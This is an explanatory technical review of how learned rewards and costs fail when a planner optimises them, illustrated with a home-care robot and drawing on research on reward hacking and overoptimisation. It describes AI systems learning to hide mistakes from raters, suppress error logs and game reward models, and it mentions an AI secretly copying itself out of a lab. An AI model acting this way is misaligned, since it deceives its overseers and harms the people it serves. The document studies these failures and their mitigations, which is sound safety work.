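Suppose the home-care robot drops one of the resident's tablets behind the fridge. If it tells her, she is annoyed, which has a cost of 3. If it says nothing and somebody finds out, the cost is 10. When people find out one time in five, silence has an average cost of 2, so a critic trained on these outcomes will predict a lower cost for silence than for telling her. The engineers could raise the penalty to 20, which makes the average cost of silence 4. But a better hiding place, where people find the tablet only one time in ten, would reduce the average to 2 again.

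In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. He argues that under such rewards, a penalty for lying becomes in practice a penalty for being caught. Small deceptions that nobody notices go unpunished, so the agent learns that it can gain from them. He expects this lesson to extend to serious misbehaviour, such as an AI secretly copying itself out of a laboratory. He says almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist, and he would prefer rewards that also respond to what the agent is thinking.

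A behaviorist reward with perfect information would penalise the silence every time, because the tablet behind the fridge is part of the state of the world. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the reward missing things, which is a safe assumption about any real reward. His claim that a habit of small deceptions would grow into a large one is less certain. He supports it by reasoning about how reinforcement learning works, not with an experiment.

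Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically what happens when raters see only part of the situation. In their model, a person sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers whichever sequence of events she expects to be better. The learning algorithm wrongly assumes that she saw everything. Let G be the true value of a sequence of events and G_obs the value she expects from what she saw. Her errors are then

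E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

where E⁺ measures how much she overestimates the robot's performance and E⁻ how much she underestimates it.

Suppose the resident's daughter rates the robot using only a camera in the kitchen. One afternoon the robot has broken a plate, and on another the resident is resting in the living room. The values are invented.

| Behaviour | True value | Value the daughter expects | Error |
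|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep up the broken plate | 5 | 5 | none |
| Push the pieces under a cupboard | 1 | 7 | E⁺ = 6 |
| Sit with the resident, out of view | 8 | 4 | E⁻ = 4 |
| Sit with her, but keep phoning the daughter with updates | 6 | 6 | none |

A robot trained on the daughter's ratings would hide the pieces and keep phoning. Hiding the pieces is what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because it looks better than the alternative by increasing her overestimate. The phoning is what they call overjustification. The calls truthfully correct her underestimate, but they make the afternoon worse by disturbing the resident's rest.

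Their main theorem shows that these are the only two ways to go wrong in this model when the same events always produce the same observations. If the highest-rated behaviour looks better than the truly best behaviour but is actually worse, then its apparent value minus its true value must be larger on average. That difference equals the average overestimate, E⁺, minus the average underestimate, E⁻, so either the overestimate has grown (deceptive inflation), the underestimate has shrunk (overjustification), or both.

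A software assistant whose evaluator reads only a log file illustrates both. If the evaluator assumes too readily that a missing message means nothing went wrong, the assistant learns to suppress the errors from a failed installation. If she suspects too readily that a missing message hides a problem, it learns to fill the log with details she would rather not read. In simulation, the assistant switched from one behaviour to another almost exactly where the theory predicted.

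One response is to let raters see more, and another is to model what they believe. If the algorithm accounts for the fact that the daughter can't see the living room, it can interpret her low rating as a sign of uncertainty. Lang and colleagues tested belief modelling in four simple cases where the standard method had failed, and it found the best behaviour in three, once by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the algorithm could infer only an average value for the two from the evaluator's choices. Many reward functions fit that average, and some make suppressing errors the best option.

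The method also requires the engineers to know how raters form their beliefs. In the tests, the evaluator was a program whose beliefs the researchers had written. They do prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided that the correct beliefs would be enough to determine those values completely. In theory, the assistant would also gain nothing by concealment if the evaluator knew exactly how it behaved and reasoned perfectly about that behavior. For example, a daughter who knew that the robot always hides broken plates would not be reassured by a clean floor.

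### Learning the wrong feature

A network can learn the wrong reward even when raters see everything and answer perfectly. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this with three simulated robots. A program compared pairs of attempts using the task's true reward, and a network learned from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true one.

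| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot should have reduced the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, where that distance equals how far the spoon is in front of the mouth. The network learned to reward lower values of this forward offset instead of the distance, and the offset is negative behind the mouth. It correctly scored a spoon touching the mouth higher than one 5 centimetres in front, but it scored a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, at −10, higher still. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon behind the person's head.

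The reaching robot learned to spin because fast movement and success had been slightly correlated in the data. In every task, the learned reward scored the robot trained on it higher than the more successful robot, so poor training of the robots can't explain these failures. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a similar confusion in a video game, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin.

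Another experiment by Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward network's input. The robot then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the network had that information. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food, so the missing information damaged the learned reward far more than the robot's ability to carry out the task.

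More data and larger networks didn't reliably help. Testing on similar data did little to reveal which networks would produce worse robots, since networks that correctly predicted 99.5% of comparisons sometimes produced worse robots than networks that predicted 98.5%. Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues compared models ranging from one with no special training to fully trained ones. A large gain in accuracy probably helps, but a small difference between two very accurate networks may not show which will produce the better robot.

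Recent reward models for real robots make related errors. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on judging whether robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.50. Models did well when the answer depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where it depended on whether two parts were properly joined. The researchers examined one model's reasoning and found that it tended to classify unclear cases as successes. A robot with that bias might count a tablet as taken when the resident had only held it to her lips.

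RoboReward 8B, the most accurate model on its own benchmark, scored only 0.62 here, worse than the general model it came from. Lee and colleagues designed it to rate progress, so a yes-or-no test may suit it less well. The panel included none of the most capable models of 2026, which might do better.

The wording of an instruction can also mislead a model. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) reworded the instruction for each robot video without changing its meaning. A model might rate the same video 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The table shows how often a model rated the same video as a failure (1 or 2) under at least one wording and as a success (4 or 5) under another.

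| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |

RoboReward had an advantage because Jeung and colleagues took the videos from RoboReward's own benchmark. Still, the result suggests that training on rated robot videos makes a model's ratings depend more on what the robot does and less on the phrasing.

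*CriticHack* (2026) examined how such errors affect a robot's behaviour. Training with a reward model called Robometer made a robot open the correct drawer 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also made the robot open a wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training with the simulator's own record of success increased only how often it opened the correct drawer. Robometer gives most failed attempts low scores, but it scores opening the wrong drawer highly because that looks like progress, so training turned some low-scoring failures into high-scoring ones. Checking only the success rate would not have revealed this problem, because that rate rose. RoboReward 8B had the same effect, and the problem also appeared on a physical robot.

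The best remedy so far is to show the network cases in which the misleading feature and the real one differ. ReQueST did this with imagined clips of an agent overshooting its goal, and the feeding robot needed the same kind of correction. Lee and colleagues did it with artificial failures. Leaving these out of the smaller model's training raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points across the whole benchmark, but hardly changed it on the one source that already contained natural failures. Tien and colleagues also got much better results on the itch task by giving the network a direct signal that the robot had scratched the right spot. These remedies work when somebody can guess which features the network might confuse, and that is harder to guess for "the resident is content" than for "the drawer is open".

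### Whose judgement, and when?

Most of these tests also assume that there is a correct answer. Mazeika and colleagues discarded pairs of clips on which their raters disagreed. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of their videos by hand and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous. These choices make sense for measuring errors, but we can learn little from the resulting accuracy figures about cases where people disagree. Disagreement may be common in a home, since even the two raters in the DROPJ car-racing study disagreed fairly often when safety wasn't at stake.

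Suppose the robot can rest a hand on someone's arm when she seems sad, or keep its distance, and 100 people rate both.

| | Rest a hand on her arm | Keep its distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of 60 people | 7 | 6 |
| Rating from each of 40 people | 1 | 6 |
| **Mean rating** | **4.6** | **6** |
| **Median rating** | **7** | **6** |
| **Share who prefer it** | **60%** | **40%** |

Suppose 60 people mildly like a robot touching them and 40 strongly dislike it. A cost function trained with squared error, which favours the mean, makes the robot keep its distance, while one trained with absolute error, which favours the median, makes it touch people. Training on comparisons also favours touching, because comparisons don't record how strongly the 40 object. An engineer might choose between these methods because one trains faster or suits the raters better, but that choice also determines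 whether the strong dislike of 40 people outweighs the mild liking of 60.

The Bradley-Terry model would give the two actions these same scores if all 100 people were nearly indifferent and each chose touching 60% of the time. It has only one score for each action, so it treats disagreement between people as randomness in each person's choices. Lang and colleagues also assume a single evaluator with fixed values, and leave the problem of raters with different, hidden preferences to other researchers.

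Engineers could record who gave each rating and learn a separate score for each person or group. The robot could then learn that this resident is one of the 40 and stop touching her arm. But personal scores don't help when several people have a stake in the same decision. If the resident wants to go out alone and her daughter is afraid she will fall, a network can predict both ratings accurately, but the engineers still have to decide how much each should count.

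One person's judgement can also change. Suppose the resident refuses to try a hearing aid but would be glad of it after a month. The people in Byrnes's example would likewise refuse the heroin drip beforehand and praise it afterwards. A rule that counts only judgements made before the robot acts rejects both plans, and a rule that counts only later ones accepts both. To accept only the hearing aid, the cost has to account for how the person's mind changed. Better hearing gives the resident new information about her choice, while heroin impairs people's ability to judge the drip. The commenter's condition that people be informed and free from manipulation is meant to capture this difference, but the resident may not be able to imagine the benefit of the hearing aid until she has worn it.

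The same commenter proposed that, instead of averaging, the AI should model the different standards by which people judge outcomes and avoid any plan that does substantially worse than not intervening by any important standard. In the example of the hand on the arm, the AI would avoid touching because it scores 1 with the second group, whichever method produced the scores. This would protect minorities better than an average does. But somebody has to decide which standards are important, and fewer plans will pass as the list grows. If the robot has to satisfy both the resident and her daughter, it may be unable either to help the resident go out or to discourage her, and doing nothing may also be a poor choice if she is about to leave without her stick.

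## Why does a planner seek out the errors in a learned cost?

A planner searches for the plan with the lowest learned cost, which is the plan's true cost plus an error, and it can't separate the two. Overestimating a good plan's cost often does little harm, because the planner can choose another plan that is nearly as good, but underestimating a bad plan's cost can make the planner choose it. The search therefore tends to end at plans whose cost is underestimated, even if such errors are rare and the planner wasn't designed to look for them.

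### Two problems of generalisation

Byrnes finds two networks in LeCun's design whose errors the planner could seek out. The rating model, which Byrnes calls the Prosociality Score Model, learns from labelled frames and then has to score whatever the robot perceives later. The critic learns from the intrinsic costs of past situations and then has to evaluate plans the agent has never tried. Either network may receive inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data. Most networks receive such inputs by chance, but here the agent's own choices help determine which ones they receive. Byrnes therefore calls both problems adversarial, with the agent as the adversary.

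His example for the rating model is an AI that gets a good score from watching films of happy people. It begins to make its own films, and while changing the settings in an editing program, it finds a texture that scores far higher than any real scene would. His example for the critic is an AI that can invent new technology, so its possible plans include some that would change the world in unprecedented ways. If the critic underestimates the cost of even a few strange plans, a wide enough search will find them. He adds that such a plan would look like a brilliant idea to the agent.

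The home-care robot could have a small version of this problem. Its planner had narrowed the options for the afternoon to plan A, helping the resident cook, and plan B, tidying up alone. Plan C is to play a doctored video on the living-room television, which the rating model scores as if the room were full of joyful people. The numbers are again invented.

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Critic's estimate of the rest | Total | True total |
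|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: help the resident cook | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B: tidy up alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C: play the doctored video | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Plan C beats plan A by two points, although it leaves the resident unfed and the floor untidy. The error comes from the rating model, since the critic correctly predicts that this model will keep giving a low cost for as long as the video plays.

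Repairing the rating model would not fix the critic's own errors. The critic might give a low estimate to another plan the robot has never tried, such as moving the resident's bed into the kitchen. Once the robot had done that, the intrinsic cost would be high and the critic could learn from it. The rating model is frozen, so it could not learn from its error and would approve the video again every evening.

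The planner can choose Plan C only if its search reaches it. The planner has to propose using the television, and the world model has to predict what the video will do to the robot's latent state. A planner that considers only the next few seconds of arm movement would never find Plan C, so a better planner with the same cost function can be more dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, misspecified objective causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They say the result applies to any objective that the industry's current methods produce, but the result does not establish how closely their conditions resemble the world a real agent would act in.

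### How errors grow with the number of plans

The effect of selection is easiest to calculate when all the plans are equally good. Suppose the cost function's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. The planner then picks the plan whose cost is underestimated the most. The last column of the table uses a standard deviation of 0.3 for the errors.

| Number of plans | Average largest error, in standard deviations | In units of cost |
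|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.46 |

When the number of plans, n, is large, the largest error grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n), but this growth can still matter. Suppose the cost function correctly gives plan A a cost of 3.0, and every other plan the robot considers has a true cost of 4.0, like plan B. The chance that at least one of these other plans appears to have a lower cost than plan A is about 0.4% if there are ten of them and about 99% if there are 10,000.

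That example is extreme because every extra plan is a bad one. If the plans' true quality also varies normally, with the same spread as the errors, then on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The best-looking of 100 plans appears 3.5 standard deviations better than average and is really 1.8 better. The best-looking of 10,000 appears 5.4 better and is really 2.7 better. As the planner searches more plans, it overestimates its chosen plan by more, but the chosen plan still improves.

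So independent, normally distributed errors can't by themselves explain why a wider search over a mixture of plans would make things worse. Either some errors must be enormous, or the errors must depend on what the plans do. Plan C's error depends on what the plan does, because the robot gets its falsely good score by spending the evening on a video instead of on dinner.

### When a few errors are enormous

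Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. What happens under heavy optimisation depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

which means that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A normal error is light-tailed. It exceeds 3.7 standard deviations for one plan in 10,000 and 4.8 for one in a million. If instead P(X > x) = 1/x², the error exceeds 100 for one plan in 10,000 and 1,000 for one in a million.

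If true values differ by only a few points, then with the heavy-tailed error the best-scoring of a million plans is almost certainly the one with the freak error, and its true value is no better than a randomly picked plan's. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are independent and X has a heavy enough tail compared with V, the average true value of the plans that score above a threshold falls back to the average for all plans as the threshold rises. If X is instead light-tailed and still independent of V, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the plans above the threshold rises without limit. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

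The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two reward models that score language models' replies. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 ordinary passages, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They then used a program that changes text piece by piece to raise its score. The best text it found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the ordinary passages, so this search found no enormous errors. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality.

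A cost function with a fixed range, such as one built on ratings from 1 to 10, can't make unlimited errors, but that doesn't rule out plan C. The drugged people in Byrnes's example got the highest possible score, 8.0. If most good afternoons score about 5, an error of a few points is enough to rank a bad afternoon above them.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers first measured this effect carefully in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people so that they would know the true score of every reply. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, then optimised a language model's replies for the proxy's score. They did this using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

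They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of replies is from the original one. With d as its square root, the gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β the damage that builds up later. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n rises to a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 replies, and falls back to zero at d = 5, while the proxy score keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, in which the learned score improves while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the gold score that would result from using a larger proxy.

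Later work has explained more of the curve. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites two theoretical papers from 2025, by Audrey Huang and colleagues and by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, which show that the rise and fall should be expected from best-of-n when n is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern in ordinary best-of-n sampling and tested a more pessimistic way of choosing. Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favourable result in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judged replies by how often they beat a competitor instead of by their average true reward. By that standard, well-tuned best-of-n is as good as any method can be, under mild conditions on the models, although it can still exploit the reward model's errors.

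The 2022 study had left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks fitting the proxy's errors. They derived the formula from a simple model in which someone picks among independent, normally distributed options using comparisons. It then fitted their experiments with language models closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation, with up to 300,000 comparisons.

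The formula suggests that collecting more ratings will do little to solve the problem. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) from 2.6 to 3.7, so a thousand times as many labels support a gain only about 40% larger.

### Low average error, high regret

Engineers usually test a learned cost by measuring its average error on data it has not seen, but they want to know its regret, the difference in true value between the best plan available and the plan the agent chooses with the learned cost. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the test data give every possible behaviour some weight. But they also prove that, for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic kinds of data that allow the regret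 to be high.

Suppose there are 100 plans, each making up 1% of the test data, and the learned cost has an average absolute error of 0.001. The errors on all the plans then total 0.1, so the errors on any two add up to at most 0.1. The planner picks a worse plan over the best one only if the errors on those two plans add up to at least the difference in their true costs. That difference is the regret, so the regret is also at most 0.1, which is 100 times the average error.

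If the doctored video makes up one in 100,000 of the test cases, underestimating its cost by 3.5 adds only 0.000035 to the average error, so the test result looks excellent. The planner still chooses the video every afternoon, with a regret of 1.5 each time. To rule this out, the engineers would need an average error far below 0.000035, and an even lower one to rule out similar errors on rarer plans.

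In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) derive the worst case for a single round of planning. When a planner compares N plans whose errors have standard deviation σ, the error on the top-scoring plan can be as large as σ√(N − 1), or about 16σ for 256 plans. If the scores are normally distributed, the top score is only about three standard deviations above the average. A small typical error therefore doesn't guarantee that picking the top plan will help. They also show that gentle search is guaranteed some gain only if the learned score is positively correlated with the true value among the plans being compared. A test on other data doesn't establish this.

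### Search and learned scores in robots

Bakshi and Bose also measured the effect in simulation. Their planner sampled 256 action sequences around the behaviour of a policy that imitated the training data, and gave more weight to those with better scores. When a setting called the temperature was high, the planner nearly averaged the sequences, and when it was close to zero, the planner took the one with the best score. The planner used the simulator itself as its world model, so prediction errors couldn't cause any of the failures. The table gives the true return, the total of the task's real reward, for different sets of labels.

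| Task | Source of the comparisons | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 2,000 from crowd workers | 480 | 262 |
| Hopping (Hopper) | 2,000 from crowd workers | 468 | 356 |
| Open a drawer | 500 from a program | 707 | 504 |
| Open a drawer | 2,000 from a program | 899 | 948 |
| Slide a plate | 500 from a program | 950 | 436 |
| Slide a plate | 2,000 from a program | 977 | 319 |

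With a perfect cost function, harder search raised the return in the running task from 884 to 980. In the hopping task, the planner did worse with harder search even when the cost function was perfect, because it looked only 20 steps ahead and did not predict its falls. Some of the decline in that task therefore did not come from the learned cost. More labels made hard search safe in the drawer task but not in the plate task.

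The worst result came from human labels. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing which was better, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs he didn't mark as undecided. Without any search, the starting policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs. The robot also opened it in all 20 runs with gentle search, but never with harder search. Across the tasks, the learned scores correctly ranked between 75% and 97% of unseen pairs, but this accuracy didn't predict how much damage the planner would do.

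Khattar and colleagues studied a robot that generates several short action sequences and uses a physics simulator as a verifier to judge which is safest and most useful. They added errors to the simulator, such as a 10-centimetre uncertainty in where objects would end up. The tasks included handing things to people and reaching past obstacles.

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, faulty verifier | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
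|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Attempts with a safety violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

Over all 60 tasks, searching with a faulty verifier was still slightly better than not searching, but it lost most of the gain in safety. On some tasks, searching more made the results worse. In the hardest group involving people, when the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completions fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out such groups after seeing the results, so these figures show that more searching can do harm, but the averages are a better guide to how often it does.

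They also counted how often the robot chose an unsafe action that the verifier had predicted to be safe. For errors in object position, they used a rule that discarded every action with a predicted violation. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of these unsafe choices rose from 95 to 161. A stricter version of the rule would not have prevented them, because the verifier had predicted no violations.

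### When the cost is a distance to a goal

Much of the planning research of 2026 uses costs that measure the distance to a goal. These costs don't measure human welfare, but they are useful for studying errors because researchers can calculate the true distance and see exactly where the cost is wrong.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) examined LeWorldModel, a small world model by LeCun and others, in a simulation of two rooms joined by a door. As in DINO-WM, the planner scored actions by the latent distance to a picture of the goal. It reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

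The problem was in the cost rather than the world model. Even 75 steps ahead, the world model's prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved. The distance between latent states, however, rose with the true distance only up to about 80 units (the largest distances in the arena were several times that), then levelled off, and fell beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal could therefore lower its cost by moving further away, and in 26 of 37 failures the agent ended up further from the goal than it had started.

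Singh tested two replacements for the cost without changing the world model. The first used a linear formula to calculate positions from the latent states, then measured the distance between them. The second was a small network trained on pairs of frames from recordings to predict how many steps apart they were. The table shows success on goals 100 steps away for two trained versions of the world model.

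| Cost | Singh's version | Original developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between latent states | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

The learned cost did better on the first version because it had captured some information about the wall. For pairs of places the same straight-line distance apart, the learned cost was 24% higher on average when the wall stood between them, while the distance between latent states was 4% lower.

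On the developers' version, the learned cost performed worse than the simpler one. It was trained on latent states of real frames, but a planner uses it to score predicted states, and this version's predictions were less accurate. The network's average error was 74% higher on predicted states than on real ones. Including predicted states in its training cut the difference to 11%, and the 34% in the table already includes that improvement. This resembles Byrnes's first problem on a small scale, because a frozen network had to score inputs unlike its training data. However, a weak world model caused much of the poor performance here. Singh tested one simple environment, with one training run for each version.

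A cost can also mislead a planner even when it measures distance exactly. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can move only along the curve (s, s²) and has to get from s = −1 to s = 2. Its squared distance from the goal starts at 3² + 3² = 18. Moving to s = 0 brings it closer to the goal along the curve but raises the squared distance to 2² + 4² = 20. The agent would have to advance by about 1.3 before its cost fell below 18, but its plans reach only 0.625 ahead. It therefore stays where it is forever, even with perfect predictions and a perfect search. When Liu and colleagues gave real planners a nearby target from a recorded route instead of the final goal, average success over four tasks rose from 9% to 60%.

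In such cases the planner is getting stuck more than it is exploiting the cost, and more thorough search can help. Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, kept the distance cost but used a search that branches out in many directions. A real robot then solved 29 of 30 block-pushing problems, compared with 23 for each of two standard planners. Extra search can improve or ruin a robot's behaviour, depending on the cost function.

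Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, start from the observation that latent distance often works well close to the goal, and extend it outwards. The agent first practises from starting points near a goal. In a successful attempt, later views are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones, so a small network learns to adjust the latent states until the later view has the lower cost. The loss for each pair is

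max(0, m + c(later) − c(earlier))

where m is the margin by which the later view should win. The agent then plans with the improved cost from starting points a little further out, collects new attempts, and trains again. Failed attempts help too, because some of them come close to routes that succeeded.

On goals it had not trained on, success rose from 54% to 98% in a world of two rooms and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze. In the two-room world, the planner solved every problem with the new cost that it had solved with the old one. The new cost also ranked positions better when the researchers moved the wall and the door, agreeing with the true walking distance on 86% of pairs instead of 72%. The method probably works well partly because the network keeps learning from places the planner has just reached, so the cost never has to extrapolate very far.

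That would be hard to copy in a home. The agent has to know when it has succeeded, and it has to start from enough places to cover the surrounding area. A ball on a flat surface has two coordinates, and the researchers warn that the number of starting points needed grows rapidly as coordinates are added. If the goal is for the resident to be content, the agent has no clear signal of success and no obvious set of nearby starting points.

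### Testing a cost before a planner uses it

Since accuracy on unseen data is a poor guide, researchers have looked for other tests. One test measures the distance between the learned reward and a trusted one. Subtracting the two rewards doesn't work, because shaping can give equivalent rewards very different values.

In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards. It converts each reward to a standard form that removes the effect of shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a sample of situations. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.7 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The two costs for the resident's trip to the kitchen, through the hall or the living room, would have a distance of 0. STARC, which Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, also removes shaping, but rescales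 both rewards to the same size before comparing them. The rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 for the garden over the street are almost equal before rescaling and as far apart as possible afterwards. Skalse and colleagues also proved that worst-case regret is low when the STARC distance is small and high when it is large.

Both measures require a reward to compare with. A simulated task has one, but nobody has the true reward for a resident's welfare. Engineers could instead compare cost functions trained on data from separate groups of raters. A large distance would indicate that something was wrong or that the groups disagreed. A small one would be less informative, since both functions might assign a low cost to the doctored video.

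Simpler checks don't need a correct answer to compare against. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, drew up eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published research on self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of the rewards. For the home-care robot, engineers could use simple arithmetic to work out the trade-offs the cost function implies. If a minor scald adds 5 to the cost and each minute of praise subtracts 0.1, the robot would accept a scald in return for 51 minutes of praise, a trade any family would reject.

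The most direct test of a learned cost is to let a planner search for plans with a very low cost and ask people whether those plans are any good. ReQueST does this during training when it shows the user clips with high predicted reward. *CriticHack* ran a similar test but replaced people's judgements with simulator records that the reward model never received. Its comparison with robots trained on the simulator's own measure of success separated the reward model's faults from those of the training method. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses the reward model's calibration at the highest scores to warn of trouble in best-of-n selection.

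Bakshi and Bose had 100 pairs of the planner's proposals ranked by true return and used the results to decide how hard the planner could safely search. In a home, a person would have to do the ranking, so the test would miss any mistake the person shares with the cost function, such as trusting a cheerful face.

A planner can also pass such a test and still produce bad plans. If people check a random sample of 100 of the plans it rates best and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that makes a new plan every ten minutes for twelve hours a day would carry out about two bad plans a day. The estimate also applies only to a planner that searches as hard as the one in the test. With a faster computer, the robot may find plans that it rates even higher and that the testers never saw.

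## Which constraints make planning with an imperfect cost safer?

People can't check every plan before a robot acts, so engineers also try to make the planner more cautious. They can make it rely less on scores that might be wrong, keep it close to behaviour people have already seen, forbid certain outcomes regardless of the gain, or limit how far ahead it plans. Each of these constraints blocks some good plans as well as bad ones.

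### Pessimism about uncertain scores

Engineers can train several cost networks instead of one, starting each from different random weights. The networks usually agree about situations like those in their training data and often disagree about others. A planner can treat the disagreement as a sign of possible error and minimise

(mean of the networks' totals) + k × (standard deviation of the totals)

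where k sets the degree of caution. Researchers call this pessimism, because it scores each plan near the bad end of the estimates. The table applies it to the choice between cooking, tidying and the doctored video, with invented spreads and k = 2.

| Plan | Mean total | Spread | Mean plus two spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: help the resident cook | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| B: tidy up alone | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
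| C: play the doctored video | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

The planner chooses plan A again. Plans A and C would tie when k is about 0.9, so the robot stays in the kitchen for any larger k.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this kind of pessimism on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a "gold" reward model as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had. In best-of-n selection, it almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%.

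The method fails when all the networks share an error. They learn from the same clips, so if the raters gave every smiling face a high score, each network may learn that smiling faces are good, including faces on a television. The spread for the doctored video might then be 0.2 instead of 2.5. Its adjusted cost would be 1.4, and the robot would play it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure. With ensembles, language models exploited the reward less, but some exploits survived because every model in the ensemble made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of one shared pretrained model, but pretraining takes most of the compute.

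For the home-care robot, engineers could combine networks that learned from different kinds of data, such as ratings, pulse and carers' behaviour. Such networks would probably share fewer mistakes, but they would also disagree more often about harmless plans, since a person's pulse and her opinion can differ for good reasons.

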